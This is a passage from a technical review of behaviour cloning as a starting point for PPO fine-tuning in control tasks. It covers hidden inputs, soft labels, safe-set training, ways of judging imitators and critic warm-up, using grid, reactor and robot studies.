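A network can learn a safeguard only if its inputs show when the safeguard applies. Suppose the tank's imitator does not receive the pressure reading. At 72 °C, the expert opens the valve if the pressure is low and closes it otherwise, but the network's inputs are the same in both cases. The cloning loss is then lowest when the network opens the valve with a probability of about 0.0001, the share of minutes with low pressure, and more data would only make that estimate more precise.

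This problem is harder to notice when the expert runs a simulator. Both experts in the study by de Jong and colleagues used forecasts of generation and consumption to predict the effect of each action. The network did not receive these forecasts, so the expert could choose different actions in two situations whose inputs to the network were nearly identical. The network matched the expert in 76.4% of test cases and only 79.1% of training cases, so overfitting was not the main problem.

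The network mostly confused actions that had similar inputs. In a sample of 2,500 states, it was right 93% of the time if the most similar state had the same label, and 44% of the time if it did not. The researchers suspect that the missing forecasts caused this overlap, but did not test this by adding the forecasts.

Class imbalance also contributed. A few actions dominated the data, and the network chose rare actions even less often than the expert did. It was also generally less accurate on rare actions, but frequency did not fully explain this, since its accuracy was 82% on the fourth most common action and 61% on the fifth. This bias is dangerous if a rare action is the only remedy for a serious condition, but it may also help, because common actions tend to work in many grid states. With random line failures, the imitator running without any simulation checks completed 86% of days,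 compared with 82% for the greedy expert and 92% for the N-1 expert. On the intact grid it completed 96%, and some of its failures followed a single bad action.

*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studied hidden information more generally, using simulated walking robots. The experts received the robot's full state, while the imitators received only a few recent observations. The loss from plain cloning grew strongly with episode length, while DAgger's grew more weakly. The paper's theory suggests that a sequence of observations can reveal the hidden state if the system behaves predictably. If it behaves randomly, the theory suggests that past observations may reveal little about the present, and some error remains even with a long history. In tests with random motor noise, a longer history did not help DAgger.

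For a rule-based expert, the direct remedy is to give the network every quantity the safeguards use, including any forecasts. If a quantity will not be available during operation, the safeguard that relies on it cannot be left to the network.

### Labels that rate every action

Ordinary cloning uses hard labels, which record only the action the expert chose. An expert that simulates its options also predicts the results of the actions it rejects, but hard labels discard this information. If two actions would reduce the maximum load to 85% and 86%, a hard label marks the first as right and the second as completely wrong.

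Hassouna and colleagues use soft labels, which give each action a share according to its predicted result. Let $\hat{u}(s,a)$ be the predicted maximum line load after action $a$ in state $s$, as a fraction of the limit. The label is

$$\Psi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big((1-\hat{u}(s,a))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big((1-\hat{u}(s,a'))/\tau\big)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the label favours the best action. At the value used, 0.01, each extra percentage point of predicted load divides an action's share of the label by about 2.7. Three actions with predicted loads of 85%, 86% and 95% would get shares of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.00003. Training then minimises the KL divergence between these shares and the network's probabilities.

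The method was tested on a grid with 118 substations, using 52 week-long scenarios and 20 random seeds. The trained controllers were an ordinary neural network and a graph neural network, which passes information along the grid's connections. Scores use the contest scale, on which doing nothing earns 0.

| Controller | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy expert | 37.91 | 3.89 |
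| Ordinary network, hard labels | 37.54 | 3.87 |
| Ordinary network, soft labels | 40.73 | 4.16 |
| Graph network, hard labels | 38.28 | 3.58 |
| Graph network, soft labels | 43.84 | 3.60 |
| PPO-trained Senior | 37.13 | 4.49 |
| PPO-trained Senior after bug fix | 39.40 | 2.98 |

With hard labels, the imitators scored about the same as their expert. Soft labels added 5.6 points to the graph network's score, with a standard error of about 1.1. All four imitators simulated their suggestions in order and took the first that brought the maximum load below 90%, so this check does not explain the gain. The researchers attribute it to what the network learns from soft labels, which is which actions work in many states, whereas the expert always takes the action that gives the lowest load at the next step.

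The bug made valid actions fail at substations next to a disconnected line, so the Senior's fair score is 39.40. The soft-label graph network, trained without any reinforcement learning, still did better. This doesn't show that PPO is unhelpful, because the Senior also had a different network and acted only above 95% load. The study did not fine-tune the soft-label imitator with PPO.

These labels also have a safety weakness, because the formula treats the thermal limit like any other load. If the only two options lead to loads of 99% and 101%, the option that overloads a line still gets a share of 0.12. An engineer could set that share to zero whenever a safe option exists. The labels also assume that no line fails, so the imitator does not learn the N-1 check from them.

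### Weighting critical states

The cloning loss normally counts every recorded state equally, although a small error may be harmless in one and disastrous in another. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, estimate the difference and use it to weight the loss. They first train an ordinary imitator and freeze it. A second network then learns to make the task fail by adding small disturbances to the imitator's actions, while a critic learns to predict how likely failure is. If $Q(s,a)$ is the critic's output, with higher values meaning worse outcomes, and $a_E$ is the expert's action, the criticality of a state is

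$$C(s) = \max_{\delta}\, Q(s, a_E + \delta) - Q(s, a_E)$$

where $\delta$ ranges over the permitted disturbances. In a hammering task, for instance, criticality peaked just before the gripper closed on the handle. A new imitator then trains with more weight on the critical states.

Across four simulated robot tasks, this raised the average success rate from 48.5% to 61.5%. Success rose from 68% to 91% in cube stacking and from 61% to 83% in hammering, but peg insertion did not improve. Poor weights can greatly reduce success. Weighting states by the gripper's distance from the object cut the average to 2%.

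The method cannot teach a recovery that is missing from the recordings, and it may underweight precautions that rarely make a difference. In the tank, skipping the low-pressure safeguard for one minute causes a crossing about one time in a thousand, so the safeguard's measured criticality would be low. An engineer who knows the safeguard matters can set its weight by hand. If the imitator gives the protective action a probability of 0.01, a weight of 100 raises the contribution of low-pressure minutes to the average loss from 0.0005 to about 0.05.

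### Pulling actions toward a safe set

If the engineer can calculate which actions are safe in a state, training can use that information directly. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, do this for a simulated racing car. A safety filter considers the network's proposed action $a$ and finds the nearest action in the safe set $\mathcal{C}(s)$:

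$$\Pi_{\mathcal{C}(s)}(a) = \arg\min_{a' \in \mathcal{C}(s)} \lVert a' - a \rVert^2$$

An action counts as safe if the car could still stay on the track by braking and steering back to the centre line. After each ordinary imitation step, training takes up to eight more steps that pull the network's actions toward the nearest safe ones. The finished network drives without the filter.

The expert was an optimising controller that itself often left the track. All the imitators below were trained with DAgger. An episode counts as a violation if the car leaves the track or turns more than 90 degrees from the track's direction.

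| Controller | Episodes with a violation | Mean lap time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 25.8% | 5.171 |
| Expert with safety filter | 0% | 5.219 |
| Plain imitation | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Imitation of the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 |
| Safety penalty added to the loss, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Alternating imitation and safety steps | 1.0% | 5.139 |

The filtered expert never left the track, but a network trained to copy it left the track in 6.7% of episodes, so safe labels were not enough to make the network safe. Alternating the two kinds of step reduced violations to 7 in 720 episodes without reducing speed. Four of the six training runs had no violations, and the other two had five and two.

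Much of this improvement came from the states that DAgger collected. A plain imitator retrained from scratch on data from an alternating run had violations in 3.6% of episodes, compared with 31% when the data came from a plain run. The filter changed only 6% to 7.5% of the actions it checked during training. Because the network uses the same weights for all states, the safety steps also changed its response to states that needed no correction, and these states accounted for at least 88% of the total change, measured by squared distance. The conditions for Cao and Borrelli's mathematical guarantee did not hold in the racing task, and the guarantee covers only training states anyway. A rare condition must therefore be in the training data before this method can correct the network's response to it.

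## Judging whether the imitator is good enough to start from

How good an imitator must be depends on why PPO starts from it. It must at least succeed often enough for PPO to find some reward to learn from, which can be measured by the share of successful closed-loop tests. If PPO could find reward without the imitator, the imitator is worth using only if it saves more training steps than were used on the expert. If failures during training have serious consequences, as they do on real equipment, the imitator must also keep the system safe while PPO tries other actions, which can be measured by the number of violations early in training.

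### Why matching the expert is not enough

Training already measures how closely the imitator's actions match the expert's, but this can understate or overstate how good the imitator is. The grid imitator described earlier agreed with its expert's first choice only 37% of the time and still scored almost as well as the expert. In a reactor, even very close agreement did not make the imitator good enough.

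*Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* trained imitators to control a simulated pressurised-water reactor whose output must follow demand. The expert is an optimising controller that plans when to add or dilute boron, which absorbs neutrons. The axial offset, a measure of how unevenly power is spread between the top and bottom of the core, must stay within a strict limit. The researchers recorded about 80,000 states from 260 simulated runs of 48 hours each, and used DAgger to add 100 runs for each imitator. They then tested every imitator on 1,000 new runs, counting a run as feasible if it never broke the limit.

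| Imitator | Difference from expert's actions | Cost relative to expert | Feasible runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, larger | 0.98% | 1.15 | 92.2% |
| Plain network, smaller | 0.80% | 1.12 | 94.1% |
| Slow, fast and external inputs encoded separately | 0.78% | 1.08 | 97.8% |
| The same, with decorrelated features | 0.68% | 1.07 | 95.3% |

The last imitator is the closest to the expert and needs the least computation to run, but it broke the limit in 47 runs, compared with 22 for the one above it. That gap is too large to come from the choice of test runs, although retraining the networks might change their order. An average difference from the expert of under 1% does not show where the errors occur, and an error matters far more when the reactor is already near its limit.

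The expert never broke the limit, so every imitator introduced failures. The researchers recommend leaving the expert in charge and using the imitator's output as the starting point for the expert's optimisation. Used this way, three of the four imitators gave 100% feasible runs and the larger plain network gave 99.6%. This saves much less computing time than letting an imitator act alone. Time per run fell from 348 seconds to between 286 and 294, compared with about 20 seconds for an imitator alone.

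### Reaching reward at all

Some tasks give a reward only when an episode succeeds. If the imitator succeeds in a fraction $p$ of episodes and a PPO batch contains $n$ episodes, the chance that the batch contains no success is $(1-p)^n$. At a success rate of 5%, this is 36% for a batch of 20 episodes and 5% for a batch of 60. With about $3/p$ episodes per batch, most batches will contain a success, so even a weak imitator can be a usable start.

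Khan, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindfolded Controller*, tested this on seven simulated tasks, most chosen because PPO alone struggles with them. Their expert is a pretrained model rather than a set of rules. It reads a text description of the situation and chooses from a list of actions, without ever seeing the reward. They trained a network to copy its choices, using plain cloning or DAgger, and then trained that network further with PPO. The table gives the average return, and higher is better in every row.

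| Task | PPO from random weights | Expert | Cloning, then PPO | DAgger, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 185.3 | 209.0 | 263.5 | 269.3 |
| Mountain Car | 0.0 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| Highway driving | 21.7 | 22.7 | 21.5 | 22.9 |
| Parking | −16.9 | −19.4 | −15.6 | −26.2 |
| MultiRoom N4-S5 | 0.000 | 0.763 | 0.679 | 0.727 |
| MultiRoom N6 | 0.000 | 0.604 | 0.471 | 0.360 |
| Skiing | −3,899 | −3,677 | −3,348 | −3,351 |

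In all seven tasks, at least one of the two imitation starts, plain cloning or DAgger, beat PPO from random weights. However, plain cloning did slightly worse than random weights in highway driving, and DAgger did much worse in parking. The benefit was clearest in the four tasks where PPO from random weights never succeeded. In Mountain Car, for example, it learned to keep the car still, because pushing the car reduces the reward and it never found the flag, where the reward would have outweighed that penalty.

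The parking results also show why the test should count successes as well as total reward. PPO from random weights hit a wall in every episode, yet its return was higher than the expert's or the DAgger version's. The penalty for hitting a wall is only 5 points, and the crash ends the episode, so the controller stops being penalized for its distance from the parking space. The controllers initialized by imitation parked in about three quarters of the evaluation episodes during training.

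In the two MultiRoom tasks, where the agent must find its way through several rooms, the fine-tuned controllers stayed below the expert. On the larger map, N6, the expert earned 0.604, while the fine-tuned controllers earned 0.471 when they started from cloning and 0.360 when they started from DAgger. Returns were close to their final level from the first training episodes, so most of the gap probably existed before PPO began. A likely cause is that the network had no memory, which PPO cannot add. The expert's description listed the doors it had seen and opened and its last five choices, whereas the network received only the current view of seven by seven squares.

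In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) wrote three sets of rules by hand, of different quality, for each of three puzzles. They used the rules to start DQN, an algorithm that learns a value for each action. In the hardest puzzle, the agent must fetch a key, open a door and pick up a box. The worst rules react only to the square directly ahead and may try the door before fetching the key. Training that started from them earned almost no return for 500,000 steps and levelled off near 0.1, while training from the better rules started at 0.3 to 0.4 and improved steadily. In the two easier puzzles, all three sets led to similar final returns.

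### Whether the head start pays for itself

Suppose PPO needs $N_0$ steps to reach a target score from random weights and $N_1$ steps from the imitator, and the expert supplies $N_E$ decisions. The number of steps saved is $N_0 - N_1 - N_E$. A PPO step and an expert decision can have very different costs, though, so it is better to give each its own price:

$$\text{saving} = c_{\text{PPO}}\,(N_0 - N_1) - c_E\,N_E$$

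In Lunar Lander, PPO reached an average return of 200 after 216,000 steps when it started from an imitator trained on one recorded landing of 357 decisions. From random weights, it had not reached 200 after a million steps. Training the imitator with DAgger cut the 216,000 steps to 83,000 but required 2,909 more labels, which seems a good trade if every step counts equally.

DAgger took more time than it saved. Its extra calls to the expert took about 30 minutes at 0.38 seconds per call, including repeats after failed answers. It saved 133,000 steps of PPO training, which take less than two and a half minutes at PPO's speed of a million steps in 18 minutes. On real equipment running at the task's 50 steps per second, those steps would take 44 minutes, so DAgger would save time overall.

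Labels from a threshold rule take almost no compute, so nearly any reduction in PPO steps is a gain. Comparing the compute used for labelling with the compute saved in PPO matters mainly for slow experts, such as the N-1 expert.

An older study, *Tackling Real-World Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Maramotti, Capasso and colleagues, 2022), did start from a rule-based expert. It trained a network to drive through a simulated neighbourhood of Parma. In the rule-based expert, Pure Pursuit steered towards points on the planned route and the Intelligent Driver Model set the acceleration. The network first learned to imitate this expert and was then fine-tuned with a reinforcement-learning algorithm related to A3C, not PPO. It reached the expert's average reward within a few episodes of fine-tuning, whereas a network trained from random weights with the same algorithm had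 not reached it by the end of the training shown.

The study shows that the method reduced the training needed, but not that it improved on the rules. It also provides little evidence about safety, because the roads were empty and the main purpose of the Intelligent Driver Model is to keep a safe distance from the car ahead.

More demonstrations usually make a better imitator, so PPO improves it less. Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues (2023) measured this in *PIRLNav* with a virtual robot that searches unfamiliar houses for an object such as a bed. They cloned human demonstrations, trained the critic on its own, and then applied PPO. With 20,000 demonstrations, PPO raised the success rate from 52% to about 62%, a gain of 10.1 points. With 77,000, PPO raised the rate from 64.1% to 70.4%, a gain of 6.3 points.

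Much of this shrinkage may have occurred because fewer fixable failures remained. The researchers traced about 36% of the best controller's 592 failures to faults in the test data, such as missing labels on objects. If no version could have succeeded in those episodes, PPO removed about 27% of the avoidable failures with the smaller dataset and 25% with the larger one. On that assumption, the better imitator was almost as easy to improve, and it still performed better after fine-tuning.

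A smaller gain from PPO therefore doesn't justify choosing a worse imitator, but it may be a reason to stop collecting demonstrations. With 35,000 demonstrations, the final success rate was already 66.4%. Collecting the other 42,000 took about 1,300 hours of human work, based on the study's average time per demonstration, and raised the final success rate by four percentage points.

### Equal scores, different results

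Ramrakhya and colleagues also compared people with two automatic experts as sources of demonstrations. One expert had a map of the house and took the shortest path to the target object. The other explored systematically until it saw the object and then went to it. Networks trained on about 12 million recorded steps from each source succeeded in 6.4% of episodes when they imitated the shortest-path expert, 44.9% when they imitated the exploring expert and 64.1% when they imitated people. The shortest-path expert took the most efficient routes but was the hardest to imitate, because the network had no map.

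The researchers then chose three imitators, one from each source, that all succeeded about 48% of the time in a set of training houses. After PPO, success in new houses was:

- 66.1% for the imitator of people
- 51.3% for the imitator of the exploring expert
- 43.6% for the imitator of the shortest-path expert

The shortest-path imitator had become very good in the training houses, so PPO seems to have refined habits that worked only there. Testing the imitators in new houses before PPO would have correctly ranked it last, but would have wrongly ranked the imitator of exploration slightly ahead of the imitator of humans.

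*From Prior to Pro* (2026) reports a similar reversal in robot manipulation, with a different fine-tuning algorithm. Demonstrations from several people produced a better imitator than those from one proficient person, but a worse controller after fine-tuning. The paper links this to more varied failures, which made fine-tuning less consistent. To supplement the imitator's average score, it proposes sampling several actions in each recorded state and counting how many a trained critic rates as good enough compared with the demonstrated result. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) casts doubt on the assumption that a better starting model gives a better final model for language models too.

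No score taken before PPO is a reliable way to choose between similar imitators. A short PPO run from each candidate is a more direct test.

### Failures while PPO explores

A closed-loop test often has the network take its most probable action every time, whereas PPO samples actions during training, so an imitator that passes the test can still fail in training. Suppose the tank needs constant cooling, three minutes without it cause a crossing, and the imitator opens the valve with probability 0.9 each minute. It never fails in the test. Under PPO, it misses three times in a row after about 1,110 minutes on average, or nearly twice in a first batch of 2,000 minutes. If the probability is 0.99, the average wait is about a million minutes. Engineers should therefore repeat the closed-loop test with sampled actions before PPO begins.

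Early training also needs monitoring. In the real-robot trials of *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, a violation meant the arm left its permitted zone or triggered a controller fault. Pretraining reduced early violations, but success dropped temporarily when online training began, so a safe result before online training does not show that the controller will be safe just after it starts.

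The raw violation counts are also hard to compare. One rival method had fewer early violations partly because it was slower to engage with the task. Another stayed safe because it kept its imitator frozen, which also limited how much it could improve. Reporting violations per attempt alongside the success rate would distinguish cautious methods from competent ones. The evidence is limited, with only two training runs per method. The pretraining was a form of reinforcement learning on human demonstrations, so the setup differs from plain cloning followed by PPO.

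Violations of each safeguard should be counted separately, because in a combined count a fall in common violations can hide a rise in rare ones. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) tracks the violation rate for each rule of the UK Highway Code over 15 rounds of reinforcement learning, using a driving model that first learned from expert demonstrations. All three algorithms tested, none of them PPO, reduced violations over the first three rounds.

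### When the imitator is too confident

An imitator that almost never departs from the expert's action is safer during exploration but harder to improve, because PPO learns only about actions it samples. If a better action has a probability of 0.0001 in a state that appears 100 times per batch, PPO samples it about once every 100 batches.

*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* traces this overconfidence to small amounts of data. Let $T(s)$ be the number of times state $s$ appears in the recording and $T(s,a)$ the number of times the expert took action $a$ there. Plain cloning fits the probability $T(s,a)/T(s)$, which is zero for any action the expert did not take in that state. The paper proves that, in some problems with too few demonstrations, at least half of all possible datasets produce an imitator that fine-tuning cannot bring close to the expert's level if it tries only actions the imitator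 would take.

The remedy is to average over all the policies that the expert might be following, given the recording. With $A$ possible actions and no initial preference among policies, the result is

$$\pi_{\text{post}}(a \mid s) = \frac{T(s,a)+1}{T(s)+A}$$

If a state was recorded three times and the tank's expert closed the valve each time, the policy opens it with probability 0.2 instead of zero. After 1,000 such recordings, the probability is 0.001. The policy is therefore random mainly in states with few recordings. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere would also randomize actions in states where the right action is well established, so an engineer could add only a little before performance suffered. In the theoretical analysis, the imitator is mostly the plain clone with a small share of this policy mixed in, and it keeps plain cloning's performance guarantee.

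For continuous actions, the method trains many networks on resampled copies of the data. Where their predictions differ, it adds more noise to the recorded actions before training the final imitator. On the simulated robot task Square, this imitator succeeded 18.1% of the time, compared with 17.9% for plain cloning, but a PPO-style algorithm starting from it needed about half as many samples to reach 75%.

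On a real robot arm, the researchers tested another form of fine-tuning, which samples several actions and takes the one with the highest predicted value. In a task of putting corn in a pot, it raised successes out of 20 from 3 to 5 for the policy trained by plain cloning, and from 7 to 13 for the policy trained by the new method.

The method needs care with a rule-based expert, because the theory is about trying every action the expert might take, and a deterministic rule takes only one action in each state. Other actions are useful only if they improve on the rule. The formula also adds the most randomness where recordings are scarce, including in rare conditions. With a single recording of low coolant pressure, the controller would close the valve against the safeguard one time in three. With 1,000 simulated recordings, it would do so about one time in 1,000. Engineers should therefore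 collect many recordings of rare conditions before using this method, or leave out the randomness wherever a safeguard applies.

### Starting from a flawed expert

Kadkol and Wong also tested experts with known faults. They took rules that a language model had written for the puzzle with the key, door and box, and replaced one or two of the eight sub-skills with random actions. When DQN started from these rules' actions, it performed well at first, but its return fell to nearly zero between 500,000 and a million steps. With one fault, it recovered only to about 0.4 to 0.7 by two million steps. This happened even when the faults were mild enough that the rules themselves still had a return of about 0.88.

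Their explanation is that training overwrote the copied behaviour before the network had learned to work around the fault. The agent also followed the rules directly less often as training went on, which may have contributed. The share fell from a quarter of its early steps to about 2.5% after some 400,000 steps.

Initializing the network differently avoided the collapse under the same schedule. The researchers cloned the rules, measured the return the clone earned from each state, and gave the network those values without any preference between actions. The network began near zero and reached about 0.9 within 500,000 steps for most single faults.

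PPO clips its policy updates and DQN has no equivalent, so PPO may not collapse in the same way. Still, a good score at the start of fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that the copied behaviour will last. If a collapse removes a safeguard, later training will restore it only if the reward depends on it.

### Deciding what to do next

An engineer with a trained imitator can work through these steps in a simulator:

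1. Test the imitator and the expert on the same scenarios, with separate results for each rare condition. Run the imitator once with its most probable actions and once with sampled ones.
2. If the imitator matches the expert and the aim was only a faster controller, stop at imitation. If it breaks a hard limit that the expert respects, consider keeping the expert in charge and using the imitator to speed it up, as in the reactor.
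3. If PPO still has something to gain, multiply the imitator's success rate by the number of episodes per batch. When reward comes only with success and the result is below about 3, use larger batches or improve the recordings and inputs first.
4. Run PPO briefly from random weights and from each candidate imitator. Compare the scores at the end of these runs, and subtract the cost of the expert's labels from any saving.
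5. Count violations of each safeguard during the same runs. If there are too many for real equipment, keep all exploration in the simulator.
6. Save the imitator before PPO changes it. If the fine-tuned controller is not clearly better in ordinary operation, or is worse in any rare condition, go back to the saved version.

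## Starting PPO without wrecking the imitated behaviour

Behaviour cloning trains the policy but not the critic, so PPO starts with a competent controller and a critic whose predictions are arbitrary. PPO uses those predictions to estimate each action's advantage, and the first estimates therefore consist mostly of the critic's errors. A few updates based on these estimates can undo much of what the policy learned by imitation.

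### How an untrained critic penalises the right action

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Normal states lead to a return of 100. Emergency states make up 10% of the states the controller visits and lead to a return of 40 after the right action and 5 after a wrong one. The imitator almost always acts correctly, so the average return in a batch is about 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94. Suppose the untrained critic predicts 94 for every state, and the advantage is the return minus the prediction.

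| State and action | Return | Advantage with the constant critic | Advantage with a trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal state | 100 | 6 | 0 |
| Emergency, right action | 40 | −54 | about 0 |
| Emergency, wrong action | 5 | −89 | about −35 |

The right emergency action gets an advantage of −54, so PPO lowers its probability. The low return comes from the emergency rather than the action, but a critic that predicts the same value for every state can't account for that.

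Such a critic is realistic, because a network whose last layer starts near zero predicts almost the same value in every state. Many PPO implementations also normalise advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation, so any constant prediction has the same effect as predicting the batch's average return. In the example, the standard deviation is about 18, so the right emergency action gets a normalised advantage of −3 and normal actions get 0.33.

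Over many samples the error cancels, because PPO pushes wrong actions down even harder. Let $p$ be the probability of the right action in an emergency. With two actions, the network computes a score for each, and $p$ depends on the gap between the scores. A sample of the right action changes the gap in proportion to $-54(1-p)$, and a sample of the wrong one in proportion to $+89p$. The average change is

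$$p \times (-54)(1-p) + (1-p) \times 89p = 35\,p(1-p)$$

This is positive and does not depend on the critic's 94. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, describe the general rule that subtracting a baseline, such as the critic's prediction, does not change the expected gradient. But they also show that the baseline can determine which policy training ends with.

The cancellation works only if wrong actions appear in the batch, and a confident imitator rarely takes them. At $p = 0.99$, on average 99 out of 100 emergency samples lower the gap by 0.54 each and one raises it by 88. A batch of 2,000 states contains about 200 emergencies. The imitator makes no mistakes in these emergencies in 13% of batches and exactly one in 27%. One mistake is not enough to outweigh the 199 correct actions, so about 40% of batches make the right action less likely. At $p = 0.999$,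 82% of batches do.

PPO's clip makes this worse. When a batch penalises an action, the objective rewards lowering that action's probability until it has fallen by a fifth. In a bad batch, this means lowering the right action's probability from 0.99 to about 0.79, while in a good batch it means lowering the wrong action's probability from 0.01 to 0.008. The actual changes depend on the learning rate and the number of optimisation steps, but the possible loss is about 100 times the possible gain.

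PPO can recover from such a drop, because a controller that errs in a fifth of emergencies gives it plenty of wrong actions to learn from. But the controller has to fail in those emergencies first, and recovery may take a very long time if they are as rare as low coolant pressure in the tank.

A trained critic leaves no large error to cancel. At $p = 0.99$ it predicts 39.65 in an emergency, so the right action gets an advantage of 0.35 and a wrong one gets −34.65. Each sample then pushes the policy in the right direction, even if the batch contains no mistakes.

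A critic whose predictions are too low causes a different problem, because every action the controller takes looks better than expected. Chung and colleagues tested this on a choice between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, using a baseline of −1. Between 5% and 22% of 100 runs settled on the worse action, depending on the step size. They used natural policy gradient, a relative of PPO, so the percentages may not carry over. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) suggests that baselines may help more by making updates less aggressive than by reducing noise.

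### Measuring whether the critic is ready

Engineers can check a critic with its explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for. If $G$ is the return observed from state $s$ and $V(s)$ is the prediction,

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(G - V(s))}{\text{Var}(G)}$$

A perfect prediction of every return gives 1, and a constant prediction gives 0. A negative value means the critic adds more noise than it removes. In the illustration, the trained critic scores above 0.99.

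A new critic's explained variance can start far below zero. *T1* (2026) trained a language model to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal. The critic's explained variance started at −33.6 and was negative in 30 of 58 logged steps. With a critic trained in advance, it stayed between 0.71 and 0.86 from the first update.

*EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that a bad critic causes poor training. The researchers used PPO to train language models to play simple grid games. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, the critic's explained variance stayed low for about 150 steps, while gradients were large and the success rate was unstable. In another game, they added random noise to a critic that was already well trained, and performance fell steadily as the noise increased, eventually collapsing. Training the critic alone for 200 steps before changing the policy made learning faster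 and steadier in both games.

They got a similar benefit by replacing the critic with the batch average early in training. This does not transfer directly to a controller, because their averages cover several attempts at the same starting problem, while a controller's batch mixes normal states with emergencies. That kind of average caused the trouble in the illustration.

A critic with high explained variance can still be badly wrong in rare states. Suppose normal returns range evenly from 80 to 120 and the critic predicts them exactly. One state in 1,000 is an emergency that returns 40 after the right action, but the critic predicts 100 there. Explained variance is still 0.97, yet the right emergency action gets an advantage of −60. Engineers should therefore measure the critic's error separately in each rare condition.

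### Training the critic before the policy

The standard remedy is to delay changes to the policy until the critic has caught up:

1. Freeze the imitator and let it run the system. Sample its actions with the same randomness that PPO will use, and start some episodes in rare conditions.
2. Record the return that follows each state, and train the critic to predict it by minimising the squared error.
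3. Continue until explained variance is high and the critic's error is small in every rare condition.
4. Unfreeze the policy with a learning rate near zero, and raise it gradually.

The critic should be trained on the imitator's returns, not the expert's. An imitator usually does somewhat worse than its expert, so a critic trained on the expert's returns predicts returns that are too high, which makes most of the imitator's actions look bad. Ramrakhya and colleagues add that when every demonstration succeeds, as theirs did, the critic will greatly overestimate returns because its training data contains no failures.

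Time limits can distort the returns too. If the tank's recordings stop after an eight-hour shift, a state one minute before the end has a recorded return of about 1, while the same state early in the shift has one near 100. The critic can't reconcile the two, because its input contains no clock. Kernbach and colleagues solve this by running episodes past their normal end. To keep the missing reward below $\tau$, when no reward is larger than $r_{\max}$, the number of extra steps must be at least

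$$\frac{\ln\left(\tau(1-\gamma)/r_{\max}\right)}{\ln \gamma}$$

For a tank without crossings, with $\gamma = 0.99$, $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\tau = 1$, this comes to 459 extra minutes. In their tests, the extension reduced total training steps by 10.4%.

### What the gradual handover is worth

In 2023, Ramrakhya and colleagues measured the effect of each part on their robot that searches houses for objects. They froze the imitator for 8 million steps while the critic learned. Over the next 4 million steps, they raised the policy's learning rate from zero to 0.000015 and lowered the critic's from 0.00025 to the same value. Training ran for 300 million steps in total. All the versions below started from the same imitator, trained on 20,000 demonstrations.

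| Handover | Success rate | Gain over imitator (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator without PPO | 52.0% | – |
| PPO immediately, with an untrained critic | 53.6% | 1.6 |
| Critic trained first | 56.7% | 4.7 |
| Critic trained first, policy's rate raised gradually | 58.2% | 6.2 |
| Critic trained first, critic's rate lowered gradually | 59.4% | 7.4 |
| All of these together | 61.9% | 9.9 |

Training the critic first accounts for 3.1 points of the 8.3-point difference between the abrupt handover and the full schedule, and the gradual changes in learning rate account for the other 5.2. The comparison was fair to the abrupt handover, since the researchers tried three learning rates for it and reported the best, but did not tune the full schedule.

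The abrupt version's performance dropped early in training and then recovered to slightly above the imitator's level. It gained 8.0 points on a measure that combines success with the directness of the route, compared with 7.3 for the full schedule. Looking only at that measure would have hidden the difference in success.

In 2026, Kernbach and colleagues tested critic pretraining more widely, on their 15 simulated robot tasks. They fitted the critic to the imitator's returns before PPO began. Compared with pretraining the policy alone, this reduced the steps needed to reach the target by an average of 30.9% across all 15 tasks. Compared with PPO without any pretraining, the average reduction was 86.1%, counting only the six tasks in which PPO alone reached the target. The gains varied widely. In Walker2D, a two-legged walking task, PPO needed 190,000 steps after cloning alone. It needed 6,000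 when the frozen imitator was first run for 49,500 steps to train the critic.

Critic pretraining did not help in three tasks. It raised total steps by 1.9% in Humanoid, 3.9% in HumanoidStandup and 9.2% in InvertedDoublePendulum. Fine-tuning took exactly as many steps as without pretraining, so the whole increase came from the extra runs of the imitator. In InvertedDoublePendulum, those runs took 1,000 steps, but PPO needed only 500, which left almost nothing to save. The researchers note that the two humanoid tasks have far more inputs than the others, but do not know why pretraining failed there.

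They also compared their method with a version of Ramrakhya and colleagues' approach, and their method needed fewer steps in 13 of the 15 tasks. Their description of that version includes the frozen phase but doesn't mention the gradual change in learning rates, which produced more than half of the benefit in the original study. The comparison may therefore understate how well the full schedule works.

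*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports no benefit from a warm-up when fine-tuning a small language model on 1,460 mathematical problems that it could already solve. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that letting a new critic influence the policy during a short warm-up generally improved later results, but it used a different kind of algorithm from PPO, one that reuses old data and has a critic that rates individual actions. A warm-up is still the safer choice for a controller that must handle rare emergencies, because a few per cent more training steps is a small drawback compared with losing an emergency response.

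A warm-up can also be too short or too narrow. *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with another algorithm that reuses old data. On hard tasks, fine-tuning failed completely without a warm-up, and a 5,000-step warm-up helped but was still too short. When the pretrained policy's behaviour varied very little, mixing random actions into the warm-up improved results.

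To collect training data for PPO's critic, an engineer can use random actions to bring the system into unusual states, then hand control back to the imitator and record returns only from that point on. The critic predicts the return from a state under the current policy, so returns that include the random actions would be too low.

### Exploration noise and the entropy bonus

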